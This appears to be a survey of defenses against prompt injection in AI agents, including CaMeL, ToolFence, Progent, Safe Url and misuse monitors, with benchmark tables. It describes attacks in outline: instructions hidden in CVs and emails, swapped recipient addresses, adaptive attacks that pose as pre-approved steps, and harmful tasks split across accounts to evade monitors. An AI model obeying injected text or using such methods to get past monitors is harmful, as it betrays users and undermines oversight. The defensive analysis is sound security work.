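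Reports from companies have a different bias, since companies decide what to publish and when. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the public learned of the flaw in June. Such delays protect users, but they also mean some known flaws are always missing from the public record. Security companies benefit from alarming findings, and companies that sell AI agents have reasons to emphasize failed attacks. OpenAI says most attempts fail, but it can count only the attempts it knows about, and it may never notice an attack that copies data without changing the assistant's answer.

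An operator's own records can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 attacks reach a detector that catches 50, and users notice and report five of the others. The records then show 50 of 55 attacks caught, an apparent detection rate of 91%. Checking a random sample of unflagged inputs would reveal the problem, but if one unflagged input in 20,000 is an attack, reviewers would need to read about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Planting test attacks in the traffic takes far less work, but it measures detection only of attacks the operator already knows how to write.

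## Defenses that do not depend on spotting the attack

A designer who expects some attacks to get past every detector can still limit what those attacks achieve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued for this approach in December 2025, and several companies and research groups have built systems that use it. Most of these systems check what an agent is about to do, while others look for patterns in an account's history.

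### Why injection may have no complete fix

NIST and many others compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work.

Programmers protect databases with parameterized queries, which fix the command before adding any user data, so the database can't run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in it to approve it, the model receives both requests in the same sequence. Developers can train the model to give the recruiter priority, or mark the CV as data, but David C argues that they are adding a distinction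 the technology doesn't have.

The article therefore treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but if they can't fix a language model, they should use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. An organization that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a model for that job. One simple rule is to give a model that reads text from some party only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the tools its owner would give the stranger.

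This argument rules out a guarantee, but a model without a built-in boundary might still ignore nearly all injections. Whether that is enough depends on how often attackers can try and what the agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results on coding tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

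### What detectors still contribute

David C warns against products that claim to stop injection and against filters that block known bad phrases, since attackers can always reword them. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, is harsher. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he gives a failing grade to a detector that catches 99% of attacks, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That standard is fair if nothing else prevents an injected email from causing a bank transfer, but it is too strict for a detector that is relied on for less.

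Detectors take little compute, and small ones such as Prompt Guard 2 add only milliseconds of delay. Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are crude, so a fast filter can remove many of them before a slower check runs. Pattern rules are also quick to change. Gavish writes that Google can respond to a new attack on Workspace, its office software, with a configuration update, which takes less time than retraining a model.

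David C recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal it early. A detector's score can help staff choose which of these records to read. A false alarm then wastes some of their time but doesn't interrupt a user's task.

### Tracking untrusted data to risky actions

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software caps the refunds. For agents, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an established technique in software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outsider. An attack needs both, so a system can block it by restricting the sink, even if it doesn't detect that the source is hostile.

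Safe Url, a safeguard in ChatGPT, applies this to web addresses. An address can carry data as well as a destination, and if an agent loads one that contains private information, whoever runs the site can read it in the server's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that it finds on the public web.
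2. When the agent is about to load an address, the system looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it automatically. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.
4. If it isn't there, the agent tries another site, or the user receives a warning and decides.

None of these steps requires judging the text that led the agent to the address. The email about a staff reorganization might have fooled the model, but the crawler's record would not have included an address containing an employee's details.

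OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list would raise so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The crawler's record also has gaps. According to OpenAI's help pages, some sites opt out of being catalogued, and ChatGPT then asks users to confirm every link to them.

The protection covers only data in the address. A page whose address passes can still contain false information or another injection. Even a public address can reveal something about the user, since a person whose agent opens a page about a rare illness may well have an interest in that illness.

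### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, plans an agent's actions before any model reads untrusted text. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. A privileged model has tools but receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

Willison's design had a weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes could make it return the attacker's. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL deals with this as follows:

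1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the quarantined model whenever a step involves reading untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tags, so an address taken from the notes counts as untrusted.
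4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. For example, the policy might allow email to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for others.

An injection in the notes can still change the address, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the tag, even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, which worries Willison, who finds such rules hard to get right even after long experience with web security. CaMeL's designers also found that information can leak indirectly, such as through errors an attacker provokes. CaMeL can also fall short in groups of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) describes a case in which CaMeL protected two agents that received an injection through their tools, but the planning model of a third agent, which handled email, then read the injected instruction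 directly and leaked private information.

### Permissions for tools and for the values they receive

A simpler approach is to list the tools an agent may use for each task. An agent summarizing a chat doesn't need to send files, so a rule can block it from sending them, whatever the chat contains. But a permitted tool can still do harm. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and a message from someone else supplies a different account number, the agent could use a permitted tool to pay the correct amount to the wrong recipient.

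*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that also checks where such values come from. A language model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, then lists the actions the task needs. For each action, it specifies where sensitive values may come from, at what stage of the task the action may be used, and how many times. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the list. If a call needs a permission that isn't listed, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

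Both features mattered in a test on Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the check on where values came from raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to add permissions hardly changed attack success, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. An agent with no defense completed 40.1% of its tasks, so a permission list fixed in advance was too strict.

The ToolFence paper also compares ToolFence with other defenses on AgentDojo and AgentLAB. AgentLAB's attacks spread an injection over several records that the agent reads during a long task. PromptArmor is a detector that uses an ordinary language model to find and remove injected text. The running times come from a sample of AgentDojo tasks.

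| Defense, on Qwen3-max | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentLAB attacks that succeed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% | 1× |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% | 1.51× |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% | 12.95× |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% | 1.63× |

Judged on AgentDojo alone, the detector looks like a better choice than CaMeL because it stopped nearly all the attacks and the agent kept most of its usefulness. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks were already in the detection model's training data. On AgentLAB, the detector stopped far fewer attacks than either system that restricts actions, though those systems also let through about a third.

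How much CaMeL reduces task completion seems to depend on the model. Here the drop was 23 percentage points. Narisetty and colleagues report that in a test by CaMeL's designers using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, an agent under attack completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Writing a correct program before reading any of the data is hard, and o3 may have been better at it.

### Earlier scores and an adaptive test

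AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so these results don't settle how strong the systems are. Narisetty and colleagues point out that detectors scored similarly well until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks, but expect permission systems to be a harder target because text that fools the model must still lead to a permitted action.

Progent, tested in June 2026, checks each tool call against rules about tools and their inputs. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task, so an attacker can try to persuade both that model and the agent. In the test, the adapted injections presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. The agent and the rule-writing model were both Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. The table gives averages over three runs.

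| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the adapted attack, but the test was not very demanding. The adapted attack did worse overall than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. On the banking tasks, successful attacks doubled, but only from about four to eight across all three runs. The office tasks can't be used to judge Progent because no attack on them worked even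 without it.

Progent's designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks, which succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, so this is a second result in the same range. The June test included neither the automated optimization that broke many detectors nor an attack restricted to permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds this type of defense.

The loss of usefulness is clearer than the gain in security. Progent cut the share of completed tasks by two fifths and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better rules and block fewer legitimate steps.

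### Judging an action together with the text before it

A detector that reads only the input can't determine whether an injection worked. A monitor can also read the agent's response, as the later Constitutional Classifiers do for chatbots. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such monitors on 2,828 transcripts of agents that had read an injection. The agent carried out the injected instruction in two thirds of the transcripts and refused in the rest.

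Two of the monitors used the same language model and read the same transcripts. The one that judged the intent of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, about chance, while the one that rated only the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985. The comparison was hard for the first monitor because the transcripts counted as harmless also contained injections, and it may have reacted to the injections whether or not they worked.

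Timing matters because leaked data cannot be recalled. With false positives limited to 10%, the action monitor raised its first alarm in time in 94.9% of the successful injections. An alarm counted as in time if it came after the agent had committed to the harmful action and no later than the tool call that carried it out. Few services could accept that many false positives. In addition, one model wrote all the transcripts, every injection was of a single published type, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. This kind of monitor is itself a language model that reads the injected text, so an injection might mislead it too.

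AttriGuard, another defense in the ToolFence comparison, tests whether a proposed tool call depends on untrusted text. It repeats the step with that text's influence reduced and checks whether the agent still proposes the call. On Qwen3-max, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against it, and the agent completed 61.2% of ordinary tasks. But repeating each step takes time, and the method can block legitimate calls when the user has delegated a decision to outside text.

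### Patterns across an account's requests

Some attacks become visible only over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question, but together they could point to a planned attack.

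To find such patterns, a provider has to keep requests for a while, group them by account and analyze each group. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions jailbreakers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Each variation might pass a detector, but the repetition is easy to notice. A change in an account's behavior can also reveal that someone has stolen it.

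Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data, so both OpenAI and Anthropic have designed ways to analyze it without holding it in readable form:

- OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the content or holds the encryption keys. Automated software examines related requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert.
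- Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storage in the customer's own cloud account. Automated software analyzes recent traffic, and alerts go to the customer's staff.

Neither announcement includes detection rates. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that covered many conversations and found that it helped, but that harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests still often got past it.

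The method depends on knowing which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider cannot always know this. If three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task, they may belong to three unrelated people or to one person who combines the answers, and the provider's records can be identical in both cases. When they are, no analysis of the records can tell the cases apart, however accurately it interprets each request.

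A monitor can still do well if honest users have long-lived accounts, because a set of new accounts then stands out. Sun and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. They tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, with wrong refusals limited to 1% for harmless requests that resembled parts of an attack and 0.5% for other traffic. Every policy either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. Verifying identities or making new accounts expensive would help more than a better classifier, but would somewhat reduce privacy and access.

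### How much each added layer is worth

Designers often combine several defenses so that one might catch what another misses. If the layers err independently, their miss rates multiply, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

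Real filters probably fall between these extremes. In the table below, every filter misses 10% of attacks. Some of those attacks get past all the filters for the same reason, and the filters' other misses are independent.

| Share of attacks that defeat every filter | Missed by two filters | Missed by three | Missed by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
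| 5% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding filters cannot lower the rate of missed attacks below the limit set by their shared weakness. *SAGE* (2026) derives a bound of this kind and warns that layers tend to fail together when they share training data, base models or definitions of harm. Buying filters from different companies may not prevent this, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work that measured correlated errors in language models from different companies. An adaptive attacker makes joint failure more likely by searching for texts that pass every filter.

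False alarms also add up across filters. If three filters each independently flag 1% of harmless inputs, and any one of them can block an input, together they block 2.97% of harmless inputs.

A second layer of defense is most useful if it catches the attacks that get past the first. A polite email from a stranger may pass every filter that checks wording, but a rule that limits who can receive company files works equally well however the email is worded.

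Google Workspace combines fixed rules with model-based defenses. Gavish lists rules that require confirmation, sanitize web addresses, and restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google also uses trained classifiers, prompted language models, and a version of Gemini trained to ignore instructions in data. When Google learns of a new attack, it generates variants, uses them to update the defenses, and then attacks whole applications with and without each change. This test measures how the layers perform together, but Gavish gives no success rates. Google also updates several layers using the same generated attacks, which could give them a shared weakness.

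### Harm within the rules

Limits on actions don't help when the attacker wants something the rules allow. In one test, ToolFence let through five of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number came from a source the system trusted. AgentLAB's attacks did better by planting false options in the records an agent consults, so the agent chose one as a normal next step.

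Some jobs require an agent to act on outside text. A user might ask it to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar, or to fetch a login code sent by a website. A system that ignores all outside instructions can't do either. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach, because nobody has worked out which of them designers can secure.

Restrictions on tools also do not prevent harm from the answer itself. A jailbroken chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any tool, and a planted document can make a summary misleading. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves misleading summaries out of scope. Defenders still have to rely on the model's training and on classifiers that check prompts and answers.

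Many of these designs pass doubtful cases to the user, who may not judge them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

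Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The figures also leave out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Users do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that designers should ask for approval only on important choices.
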